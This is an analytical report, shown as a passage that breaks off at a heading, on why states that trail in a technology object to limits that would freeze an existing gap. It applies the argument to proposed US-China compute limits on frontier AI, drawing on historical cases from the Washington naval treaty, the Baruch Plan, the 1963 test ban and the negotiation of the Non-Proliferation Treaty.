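# Trailing states' objections to AI limits that would freeze an existing gap

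## What the objection claims and which limits it applies to

Governments sometimes negotiate limits on a powerful technology, such as how many warships each may own or which states may have nuclear weapons. States that are behind often object that the limit would make their inferior position permanent. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic nuclear delivery vehicles (the missiles and bombers that carry the weapons). The Soviet Union refused, arguing that a freeze would hold it in strategic inferiority, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*. Chinese commentators made much the same argument in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a worldwide slowdown in AI.

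In this report, the leading state is the one ahead in the technology, a trailing state is one that is behind but could still gain ground, and the gap is the difference in capability between them. The two main powers in AI, the United States and China, compete over frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Developers train and run these models on compute, meaning chips and data centres. Compute is expensive. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the 2026 spending plans of four American technology giants at $650 billion, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years. How far behind China is depends on the measure. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes about seven months, while Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* in the Chinese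 state-run Global Times, cites a Stanford figure of 2.7 percent in model performance.

### Four premises

Spelled out, the objection needs four premises:

1. The limit fixes the present positions of the two states.
2. Without the limit, the trailing state would have narrowed the gap.
3. The position each state holds under the limit turns into lasting power.
4. The danger that the limit averts does not make up for what the trailing state loses.

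Whether a limit freezes the gap between states depends on what it restricts. Finke, who examines how states might relax an AI agreement over time, assumes a cap on the compute used to train a model, and points out that AI would still improve under it because developers would find better data and algorithms. Lamberth and Scharre report in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the compute needed for a given level of performance in image classification halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a state with three fifths of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms would need less than seven months to reach the performance the leader had on the day of the freeze. The leader's algorithms would improve too, so this alone does not close the gap. But states could still compete on data and algorithms, and the trailing state may do better there than it did with chips.

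Some people on the leading side believe that a lead can last. Anthropic argued in 2026 that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they closed the loopholes in chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from training models on the outputs of American ones. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes this, arguing that AI development has no finish line, that competitors copy each advance, and that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The nuclear example is weaker than it looks because the monopoly ended when the Soviet Union built its own bomb, which a freeze would have forbidden. A trailing state can therefore learn little about how long a lead would last under a treaty from evidence that leads erode in open competition.

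The prospect of a long-lasting limit also changes how states bargain before they sign. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models two phases, in which states first bargain over the terms and then live under them in a repeated game where each is tempted to cheat. The more states care about the future, the easier enforcement becomes, because a state that cheats now loses cooperation later. But caring about the future also gives them a reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with those terms for a long time. A trailing state that stalls over a permanent limit may therefore be seeking a larger share rather than objecting to limits as such.

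The last premise is a comparison, which rough numbers can illustrate. Suppose a trailing state thinks the loss of position from signing would be a tenth as bad as the catastrophe the limit is supposed to prevent. If it weighs only expected losses, it should sign when the limit cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points and refuse when the cut is smaller. Two governments that agree on everything about AI except the size of that cut could still reach opposite decisions. Finke expects states that believe more strongly in the danger to worry less about sovereignty, and cites nuclear inspections, which governments accepted although they might otherwise have found them expensive or intrusive.

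### A complaint about relative position

A trailing state can object to a limit and still think AI is dangerous, because a limit can reduce the danger to both states while leaving one at a disadvantage to the other. In September 2026, China's minister of state security published an essay on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the country's political regime, but Beijing still dismissed the American calls to slow down, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

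Political scientists discuss this as the problem of relative gains. Modern realism, the school that sees states chiefly as rivals for power, holds that states often fail to cooperate because they fear that others will gain more. Grieco, Powell and Snidal debate this claim in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) found that concern with relative gains obstructs agreement between two states, but has less effect when there are more than two competitors. Roughly, this is because a state that gains less than its partner may still gain on everybody else.

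AI is uncomfortably close to the two-state case. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the United States and China as the primary actors, without whom no AI agreement would work. Having few parties is usually considered an advantage in arms control, and Lamberth and Scharre note that Cold War agreements were easier because only two superpowers had to consent. That seems right to some extent, since fewer parties need persuading, but it also means that each state has only one rival to measure itself against.

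The leading state can also argue that a limit would weaken its relative position. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, as Qi reports. If only two states matter and both comply, the same limit cannot worsen both states' relative positions. So Johnson and the Chinese commentators must have different limits in mind, or disagree about who would cheat or how the race would go without a limit.

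Suspicion of the leader's motives has some historical basis. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists three reasons for negotiating (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that policymakers have tended to pursue several at once. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the last US-Soviet arms talks, Presidents Reagan and Bush steered those talks towards arms control that helped the United States keep its military primacy. But the leader's motive is not a reliable guide to a limit's effects, because a trailing state can benefit from a limit proposed for selfish reasons or be harmed by one proposed in good faith.

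### Five kinds of measure

A freeze holds each state at its current level, so a leading state with 100 units of compute and a trailing state with 60 would stay at those amounts.

A ratio limit gives states unequal quotas in a fixed proportion. At 5:3, if the leader's quota is 100, the trailing state's is again 60. Unlike a freeze, a ratio limit allows the quotas to change as long as the proportion stays the same. Raising them to 200 and 120 would double the difference between them, from 40 to 80.

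A common ceiling sets the same upper limit for every state. If the limit is 100 units, a leader already at 100 has to stop, while a trailing state at 60 may add another 40.

A cut-off date reserves a privilege for states that already had the technology by that date, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the example, the rule might allow only states with more than 80 units on a certain day to go above 80 afterwards. The leader could then continue, while the trailing state would have to stop at 80.

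Supply denial means that a state refuses to sell or share technology with another state but does not limit itself. The target state does not have to consent. One example is the American controls on AI chips for China, which Lamberth and Scharre date to October 2022. If such controls worked perfectly, the trailing state would stay at 60 while the leader built as much as it liked.

The effect of any of these limits on the trailing state depends on how much compute each state would have reached without it. The table compares a race in which the leader would have reached 200 and the trailing state 90 with one in which they would have reached 130 and 120. It assumes full compliance, completely effective supply denial, and a trailing state that builds as fast under a limit as it would have without one, up to the level the limit allows. The percentages give the trailing state's compute as a share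 of the leader's.

| Measure | Race heading for 200 and 90 | Race heading for 130 and 120 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 and 90 (45%) | 130 and 120 (92%) |
| Freeze | 100 and 60 (60%) | 100 and 60 (60%) |
| 5:3 ratio limit, leader's quota 100 | 100 and 60 (60%) | 100 and 60 (60%) |
| Common ceiling of 100 | 100 and 90 (90%) | 100 and 100 (100%) |
| Cut-off date, latecomers held to 80 | 200 and 80 (40%) | 130 and 80 (62%) |
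| Supply denial | 200 and 60 (30%) | 130 and 60 (46%) |

In the race heading for 200 and 90, the freeze improves the trailing state's relative position, leaving it with 60 percent of the leader's compute instead of 45, although it has 30 units fewer than it would have had. In the race heading for 130 and 120, the same freeze leaves it much worse off. The objection therefore depends heavily on the premise that the trailing state would have narrowed the gap. That premise is hard to argue about because nobody will observe the unrestricted race if the limit takes effect.

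The break-even point also depends on how the gap is measured. A freeze neither helps nor harms the trailing state if, without it, the state would have stayed at 60 percent of the leader's level (measured by share) or 40 units behind (measured by difference). The two measures can give opposite results. A race that ended with the leader at 200 and the trailing state at 130 would raise the trailing state's share to 65 percent but widen the difference to 70 units. A state that says a freeze would harm it therefore has to specify which measure it cares about.

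Chinese views of the forecast have differed. In January 2026, people from the Chinese AI developers Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). If they were right, a freeze might have suited China. By September, Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert whom Qi interviewed, was attributing the American calls for a slowdown to the rapid improvement of Chinese models. Ma argued that a leader that finds it harder to stay ahead wants "everyone else to slow down".

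Supply denial makes the forecast even harder to agree on. Brookings attributes the compute shortage of Chinese AI labs to both American export controls and limited capital. Suppose the race would take the leader to 200 and the trailing state to 90 with the controls in place, but to 130 and 120 without them. The leader will compare a freeze with the first pair of numbers and find it generous, while the trailing state will compare it with the second because it regards the controls as an injury that should not count as the normal course of events.

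The common ceiling gives the trailing state a good result in both columns of the table, so it is hard to object to on grounds of position alone. However, the table's assumptions make the ceiling look somewhat better for that state than it would be. A trailing state learns partly from the leader's work, so its progress may slow as it catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that a follower six months behind would need twelve months to reach a leader that had stopped. Permission to own 100 units is also of little use to a state that cannot buy the chips. Amodei's essay of September 2026 asked for both global pacing (a slower advance of frontier AI) and continued restrictions on chip sales to China, as Associated Press reported in *China rejects Anthropic CEO's call to curb its AI development* (2026). The Global Times called the proposal a plan for containment, China's word for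 American measures that it says are meant to hold back its development. The chip restrictions fit that description better than the pacing does.

### Three complaints that often run together

Trailing states rarely object only that limits would freeze the gap. They may also complain that the rules are unequal or that they had no part in making them, and a concession on one of these points may not address the others.

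Ratio limits and cut-off dates are unequal rules because they give states different rights on paper. In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Tannenwald contrasts the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members, with the chemical and biological weapons treaties, which put the same ban on all members. Tannenwald argues that states can tolerate such inequality while it has a principled basis and they expect it to end, even if the end is far off. On that view, an expiry date or a credible promise of disarmament could answer much of the complaint without changing the quotas.

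Equal rules can have unequal effects. Winston Churchill, then a British cabinet minister, illustrated this with a parable in a speech of October 1928, which appears in the International Churchill Society's *August 24, 1928* (1928) (the title has the wrong month). The animals in a zoo hold a disarmament conference. The rhinoceros wants to ban teeth and allow horns, which it considers defensive. The lion and the tiger defend teeth and claws. The bear wants to ban both teeth and horns and let the animals settle their quarrels with a good hug. Each proposal applies the same rule to every animal but spares the proposer's own weapons. Similarly, a freeze on compute applies the same rule, "Nobody builds any more", to a state with 100 units and a state with 60. The objection that it preserves the gap is about the rule's effect.

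Exclusion from making the rules is another separate matter. Harald Müller, a German scholar of arms control writing for the Hiroshima Report (2013), says that it is a question of procedural justice when developing countries are absent from the "exporter clubs" that regulate trade in sensitive technology. He treats the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states as a further source of conflict. Part of the Chinese reaction in 2026 was also procedural. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms.

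Giving a trailing state a role in writing the rules would address its complaint about exclusion, but not its complaint about the gap. The draft agreement on superintelligence makes the United States and China the first members of the Executive Council that would govern it. China would then help write the rules, while governments such as Brazil's or India's could object that they were excluded. A freeze that held the United States at 100 and China at 60 would still keep China behind.

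## Warships and atomic bombs: early objections, 1921 to 1964

### The naval ratios

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could not easily afford. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington that November by offering to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships of the time) and to scrap some if the other powers did the same. He proposed fixing the American, British and Japanese fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. The powers signed a treaty based on this ratio in February 1922. The official text, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924), allows 525,000 tons each to the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

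Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of American strength, or 367,500 tons, which was 52,500 tons more than 60 percent would allow. The difference equalled only one and a half ships of the largest permitted size, but it was disputed for fifteen years. Sadao Asada explains why in a chapter of *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), edited by Goldstein and Maurer. Japanese planners had gathered from intelligence reports that the American navy thought it needed at least a three-to-two superiority to advance across the Pacific and blockade Japan. If Japan had 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, below that ratio. At 60 percent it would be 1.67 times as large, above it. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the American navy's own assessment was much the same, which is why the Americans asked for 60 percent.

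The Japanese delegation split over the offer. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert, opposed it, but Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the delegation, wanted to accept.

Kanji made the objection in almost its modern form. He saw the American proposal as a demand to freeze the status quo, which would replace Japan's naval supremacy in the Far East with American hegemony. He called it an "unequal treaty" and held that a sovereign state had a right to parity, so 70 percent was already a concession. He also argued that a limit on peacetime fleets hurt Japan more than the United States. American industry could build warships once a war had begun, so the United States could manage with a modest fleet in peacetime, whereas Japan lacked that capacity and had to win early with the ships it already had.

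Tomosaburo started from the same facts about American industry and reached the opposite conclusion. He had designed Japan's large building programme, but in February 1919 he told a parliamentary budget subcommittee that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "it is a foregone conclusion that we are simply not up to it". Asada writes that Tomosaburo expected a continued race to ruin Japan financially. A treaty would limit the American fleet as well as the Japanese one. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the Americans would have to shrink their navy, which would then threaten Japan less.

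Tomosaburo also got something in return. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, an exhibition from Japan's national archives, records that he agreed to the ratio in principle and then proposed a ban on new or improved naval bases in the Pacific. The final agreement kept American fortifications in the Philippines and Guam as they were. Tomosaburo thought these bases mattered more to a Pacific war than a few points in the fleet ratio. This is plausible, since a fleet fighting thousands of miles from home needs somewhere to refuel and repair.

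The two men disagreed mostly about whether war was coming. Kanji thought it was, so to him a limit that left American shipyards untouched was hardly a limit. Tomosaburo held that avoiding war with America through diplomacy was "the essence of national defence". If diplomacy could prevent the war, there was less reason to worry about the shipyards and more reason to value the savings.

Tomosaburo won by overruling his subordinate Kanji and securing Tokyo's approval through a private channel. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, Kanji shouted, in tears, that war with America had started. Opposition to the treaty then grew inside the navy. In 1922 the Naval Academy admitted less than a fifth as many cadets as the year before. Tomosaburo was already ill when he became prime minister that June, and he died in August 1923. Six months before his death, he reluctantly approved a new defence policy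 adopted by the army and navy staffs, which named the United States as the main hypothetical enemy and called a clash inevitable sooner or later.

Kanji's side kept up the objection. In 1930, during negotiations to limit smaller warships, Kanji, then chief of the Naval General Staff, protested to the prime minister against an "inferior ratio" of 60 percent in heavy cruisers, according to a Tokyo newspaper article that the American ambassador forwarded in *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State*. By 1934 Japan wanted to replace ratios altogether with what it called a common upper limit. An official American account on ibiblio, an online library, describes this as changing 5-5-3 to either 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. In 1922 tonnages, 3-3-3 would have required the United States and Britain to give up 210,000 tons of capital ships each, while 5-5-5 would have allowed Japan to add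 210,000.

Japan said it preferred the lower figure. Its stated principles were that the ceiling should be as low as possible and that states should abolish or drastically cut offensive arms. A newspaper printed them under the headline *FULL SECURITY* (in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive). Japan's negotiator Matsudaira told the British that his government would not accept "shadow without substance", according to US State Department records. The Americans answered that equal fleets would not reflect countries' different needs. They recognised Japan's right to equal security, but a power that fights near its own coast can be equally secure with fewer ships.

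In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty. Its ambassador in Washington, Saito, said in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan had no intention of "naval aggrandisement". Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and the treaty lapsed at the end of that year. A Japanese spokesman insisted, according to *JAPAN WITHDRAWS* in Papers Past, that Japan did not mean to build up to the British and American level. If so, Japan wanted the right to an equal fleet rather than the fleet itself, and its complaint was more about unequal rules than about the gap in tonnage. The other powers had reason to doubt this, because Japan had already seized Manchuria. The competition in giant warships then resumed, as Goldstein and Maurer recount.

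### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only state with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous use of atomic energy, from the uranium mine onwards. He set out the order of events in his speech of 14 June, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946):

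1. During the negotiations, the United States would disclose only what other governments needed to understand the proposal.
2. Once states had ratified a treaty and created the authority, the United States would join other nations in giving it the further information it needed for its work.
3. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, bring them under its control, and manage all plants that made dangerous quantities of bomb material. Its staff would have free access to member countries.
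4. When this system was working and states had agreed on punishments for violations, the manufacture of bombs would stop, the owners would dispose of existing bombs, and the authority would have full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy.

Baruch left the stages in between for the authority's charter to set. He gave no dates, and did not say who would judge when the system had become adequate. He also wanted no veto over punishments, so the other members could have outvoted the Soviet Union. The idea of releasing secrets gradually came from the plan's predecessor, the American *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which described disclosure "by progressive stages".

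Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a counter-proposal. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled home its main terms as Soviet newspapers had reported them. States would first agree to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, and detailed controls would follow. Soviet diplomats objected that Baruch's order of events would preserve the American monopoly while other countries opened themselves to inspection. According to United Nations records, they later argued in the Security Council that the Commission's task had been to prohibit the weapons as well as control atomic energy.

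The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed a world without national atomic bombs, but each wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have handed over its uranium and given up its bomb programme while the United States was still armed. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making some.

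The objection was reasonable for the transition period. It is less clear that the plan would have made the Soviet position permanently inferior, since the Americans were eventually supposed to give up their bombs. But they would still have known how to make them, so if the agreement collapsed, they would probably have been the first to have them again. Baruch estimated that another country might need several years to make a bomb from nothing, or twelve months if it seized one of the authority's plants once the basic information was widely known. He proposed spreading the plants around the world and giving the authority the know-how, which would have narrowed the American advantage without quite removing it.

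On 30 December 1946 the Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks continued without result, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether better American terms would have changed the Soviet position. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Soviet documents in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely, but the archive's introduction says they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Historians who take this view see the objection mainly as a way to defend a decision already made. Others put more weight on the American terms, which gave Stalin little reason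 to reconsider. The first view seems stronger because the programme came before the terms. Still, Stalin's decision to build the bomb when there was no agreement does not show what he would have done if the Americans had offered to disarm earlier.

### The test ban of 1963

In July 1963 the Soviet Union, now on the other side of the argument, agreed with the United States and Britain to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Partial Test Ban Treaty still permitted underground tests. The rule was formally the same for everyone, but the three powers had already tested many weapons and could go on improving them, while China had not yet tested one and would find it harder to start underground.

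China's government attacked the treaty in a statement on 31 July. Taiwan Review's *News from the Mainland* (1963), a hostile publication from the rival government in Taiwan, quoted the statement. It accused the three powers of "attempting to consolidate their nuclear monopoly" and to restrain countries under nuclear threat. It argued that the treaty legalised the continued manufacture, stockpiling and use of nuclear weapons by separating a halt to testing from a ban on the weapons themselves. China refused to take part in what it called a "dirty fraud".

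The statement also contained a counter-proposal, which Premier Zhou Enlai repeated word for word in a letter to the world's heads of government, printed in Peking Review (1963). All countries would promise to "prohibit and destroy nuclear weapons completely, thoroughly, totally and resolutely". They would not use, make, test, stockpile or trade them, and would destroy existing bombs and the missiles and aircraft that carried them. As first steps, states would dismantle all military bases on foreign soil, set up four nuclear-free zones (one covering the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan), stop trading in nuclear weapons and the data for making them, and end all tests, including those underground. A conference of all heads of government would discuss the plan.

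This proposal resembles Gromyko's, except that the Soviet Union would also have had to disarm. It would have required far more of the leading states than of China, which had no bombs to destroy and few foreign bases to close. However, China would have had to give up its own test.

The US ambassador in Warsaw, John Cabot, met the Chinese envoy, Wang, on 7 August and objected that general disarmament was impossible without verification, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963). Wang's second complaint was about exclusion, and an invitation to the talks could have met it. He asked how a few nuclear powers could take decisions about the fate of humanity into their own hands, and said that no major international question could now be settled without China.

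Chinese leaders said much the same in private, which suggests that the public statement was more than propaganda. On 12 August, Foreign Minister Chen Yi told Pakistan's ambassador that China could not sign "because this treaty is targeted against us". The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963) shows that Chen feared legal underground tests would give the United States and the Soviet Union a nuclear and political monopoly. The State Department publicly denied that Washington and Moscow were colluding to keep China from acquiring the bomb, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*.

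The Soviet government replied that China did not need a bomb. In a statement preserved in Papers Past, it said that China's leaders could safely attack the treaty only because Soviet power protected them. Beijing rejected this protection. One of the main arguments in another document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive is that socialist countries could not depend on the nuclear power of one socialist state. China had recent reason to doubt Soviet support, because the Soviet Union had ended its help with China's bomb programme in 1959.

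France also stayed out of the treaty. It had tested its first bomb in 1960 but was far behind the two largest nuclear powers and wanted to keep testing. Papers Past's *Critical Of China* reported that the Soviet newspaper Pravda professed surprise at people in Beijing agreeing with the French supporters of nuclear tests. An American ally and a communist state had reached the same position, which suggests that being behind mattered more than ideology.

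China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, less than fifteen months after its earlier statement. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) gave the aim as "to break the nuclear monopoly of the nuclear powers" and eventually to eliminate the weapons. It promised that China would never use them first, and again proposed a world summit. It also argued that the nuclear powers would be more willing to disarm once their opponents were armed, since "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty". China later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a recognised nuclear state, but it now refuses nuclear arms talks with the United States. In July 2024 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs again said that China had built the bomb to "break the nuclear monopoly".

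### Would the gap have closed without a limit?

Both nuclear latecomers closed the gap, at least in the sense that they got the bomb. The Americans had expected this of the Soviet Union. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science for the US government, thought in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was further off about China. The American diplomat Averell Harriman said in July 1963 that Khrushchev had told him it would be "a long, long time" before China had a nuclear capacity of any importance. A single test may not amount to such a capacity, but China's came much sooner than his remark suggested.

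In 1964 China had a handful of bombs at most, while the United States had tens of thousands. China could still reasonably think it had gained a great deal, because the first few bombs change a state's position much more than the next few hundred do, and a leading state cannot cancel that gain by building faster.

Battleships were different because navies counted them against the enemy's, so a richer rival could wipe out Japan's gains by building more. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan came to the conference with 55 percent of America's capital ships and 18 percent of its gross domestic product. If those figures are roughly right, the 60 percent that Kanji called an inferior ratio was slightly better than what Japan had. Assuming that ships cost the same in both countries, Japan would have had to spend about 3.3 times as large a share of its income on capital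 ships as the United States did to hold 60 percent in an unrestricted building race, and about 3.9 times to hold 70 percent.

Tomosaburo's reply to the objection is strong because he compared the treaty with the race that Japan would otherwise have faced, whereas Kanji compared it with the parity he thought Japan deserved. But Tomosaburo's forecast was open to doubt too. The United States could outbuild Japan, but Congress had to vote the money and might well have refused to finish the American programme. Japan could then have ended up above 60 percent without a treaty, which is why many American naval officers thought their own side had made the bad bargain. The treaty protected Japan against the worst outcome but may have ruled out a better one. After 1936 Japan built without treaty limits, and during the Second World War American shipyards outbuilt it many times over.

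A similar dispute is possible over AI. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, has argued that key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind even if AI developers matched the secrecy of Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory. That would support a trailing state's hope of catching up. But if results depend mainly on how much compute a state can afford, Tomosaburo's calculations are the better guide.

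His reply also works only if the limit binds the leading state. The naval treaty stopped American construction at once and sent ships to the scrapyard. Baruch's proposal to the Soviet Union left American disarmament until the last step, and the test ban offered China no reduction in anyone's arsenal. A Chinese official making the same argument in 1963 could have cited few benefits beyond, perhaps, less radioactive fallout.

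## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty answered the objection, 1965 to 1970

The next nuclear treaty, unlike the test ban, was openly unequal. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted other states to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, while the existing nuclear powers kept theirs. The treaty would achieve little unless the disadvantaged states signed it, so they had some bargaining power.

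They used it mostly in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which the two superpowers co-chaired. Eight of its members were non-aligned (in neither Cold War bloc): Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France had a seat but did not use it, and China had none.

### What "balance" meant

The first American and Soviet drafts date from August and September 1965, according to a committee report in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. The eight non-aligned states responded with a list of principles that any treaty should follow. The General Assembly adopted the list on 19 November as Resolution 2028 and printed it the next year, in the UN General Assembly's *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966). The principles were roughly these:

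1. The treaty should have no loopholes that would let nuclear or non-nuclear powers spread the weapons, directly or indirectly.
2. It should contain "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between the two groups.
3. It should be a step towards general disarmament and, more particularly, nuclear disarmament.
4. It should have workable provisions to make it effective.
5. It should leave groups of states free to set up regional zones without nuclear weapons.

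The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1372nd Meeting* (1965) records that Pakistan's delegate asked before the vote whether the principles were a moral exhortation or conditions that a treaty had to meet. This was a good question because the second principle can be read in at least two ways. The balance it called for could be a bargain, in which states that gave up the bomb received something in return, or it could mean that all states accepted the same duty.

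India held to the second reading. Its government told the Parliament of India (1967) that it would judge any draft by Resolution 2028. Its ambassador in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, complained that other delegations kept treating the non-aligned states as if they wanted compensation. "Nobody wants any compensation", he said, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967). India wanted every state to stop producing fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb) for weapons.

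Canada's delegate, E. L. M. Burns, answered that India had misread the word "proliferation". He traced it through earlier UN resolutions and concluded that it meant the spread of weapons to more states, not the growth of existing arsenals. He added that if five people have smallpox, nobody insists on curing them before vaccinating everyone else. Burns was probably right about the history of the word, but his analogy assumes that the nuclear states were trying to disarm. His argument appears in the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Sixth Meeting* (1967).

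### Unequal duties and unequal inspections

The United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters* summarises the identical drafts that the superpowers submitted on 24 August 1967. Under Article I, states with nuclear weapons promise not to hand them to anyone or help other states make them. Under Article II, the other states promise not to receive them, make them or seek help in making them. The first promise was easy for the superpowers to make, since they had little wish to give their bombs away, but the second barred the other states from a whole class of weapon.

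On 28 September Trivedi asked for a different Article II, under which every party would undertake "henceforth not to manufacture" nuclear weapons. He pointed out that British and French delegates had argued in the 1950s that the weapons would spread unless the existing powers stopped making them. The powers had not stopped, and France and China had since tested bombs. He said that Article II as drafted gave the nuclear powers a licence to keep making weapons, according to the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967).

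Although India was a trailing state, it was asking only for a freeze. Trivedi distinguished disarmament, which means destroying weapons, from what he called non-armament, which means not making more of them, and he asked only for non-armament. The United States and the Soviet Union would have kept every bomb they had, and India would have stayed at zero. Trivedi said that India was not happy with the status quo. But a freeze would at least have stopped the gap from growing, whereas the treaty on offer limited only the states without nuclear weapons.

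The American delegate, Adrian Fisher, replied that the United States supported a halt in the production of fissile material and had proposed one about a dozen times since 1964. But he thought that if states had to settle every difficulty with a halt first, including verification, they would get neither the halt nor the treaty. India won no concession on this point, and Articles I and II went into the next draft unchanged.

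Trivedi's prediction that the weapons would keep spreading was mostly wrong. The superpowers' combined arsenals grew until the 1980s, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons (Raina 2016, *A Paradox of Shifting Sands*). That weakens India's claim that only its solution could work, though it does not affect the complaint about fairness.

Article III, on inspections, was blank in the August draft because the superpowers had not agreed on it. Sweden proposed that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) should inspect civilian nuclear plants in all states, starting with those that had no nuclear weapons and gradually including the nuclear powers. India also wanted universal inspections, and suggested concentrating on the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, since mines and reactors pose no military danger on their own.

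The draft of January 1968 required inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. Fred Mulley, the British minister at the talks, defended this in the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1968). He argued that inspections existed to catch states diverting material into weapons, so it would be absurd to look for this in states that were allowed to make them. But he admitted that clumsy inspections could give exempt countries a commercial advantage. Britain had therefore offered in December 1967 to open its own civilian plants to inspectors, a voluntary step that partly addressed the commercial concern.

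### Reactors and peaceful explosions

The non-aligned states did better where they asked for a bargain. Their most effective delegate was Mexico's Jorge Castañeda. In his speech of 19 September 1967, recorded in the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967), he mostly asked the superpowers to turn what they had already said in the preamble or offered vaguely into legal obligations.

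The August version of Article IV protected every state's right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but didn't require any state to help others do so. Castañeda wanted advanced countries to have a duty to contribute to nuclear industry elsewhere, especially in states without nuclear weapons. He said that if those states gave up certain experiments forever, it was only fair for them to receive the scientific benefits. Burns worried that the word "duty" might put a country in default if it turned down a request for a reactor.

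The January draft obliges parties to cooperate in developing peaceful nuclear energy, especially in states without nuclear weapons, a phrase that came from Mexico's amendment. It does not specify how much help any party owes. Castañeda had expected this, and called his own version an imperfect obligation whose practical value would depend on the will of the nuclear powers, partly because private firms owned many of the patents.

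Another dispute concerned peaceful nuclear explosions. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear charges, and the draft treaty barred states without nuclear weapons from developing such charges. Brazil's foreign ministry warned that the ban would create "an irreparable relationship of dependence". Nigeria's delegate, Sule Kolo, doubted that states should be asked to accept "perpetual inferiority in any field of knowledge". Trivedi wanted the treaty not to cover peaceful explosives.

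The trailing states had the weaker case on peaceful nuclear explosives. Burns said that experts working on a UN report had been asked informally whether a peaceful device differed from a bomb, and had answered without dissent that it did not. An exemption for peaceful explosives would therefore have allowed any state to build and test what was in effect a weapon. Mexico proposed instead that the nuclear powers carry out peaceful explosions for other states through an international body, without charging for research and development. Article V adopts much of this proposal. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the United States later assured Nigeria that Article IV also covered the exchange of information on peaceful uses of explosions.

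The peaceful nuclear explosion service promised in Article V turned out to be of very little use, because the canals and harbours it was meant to excavate were never built. The states that had pressed for it could hardly have known that in 1967.

### Why Article VI has no timetable

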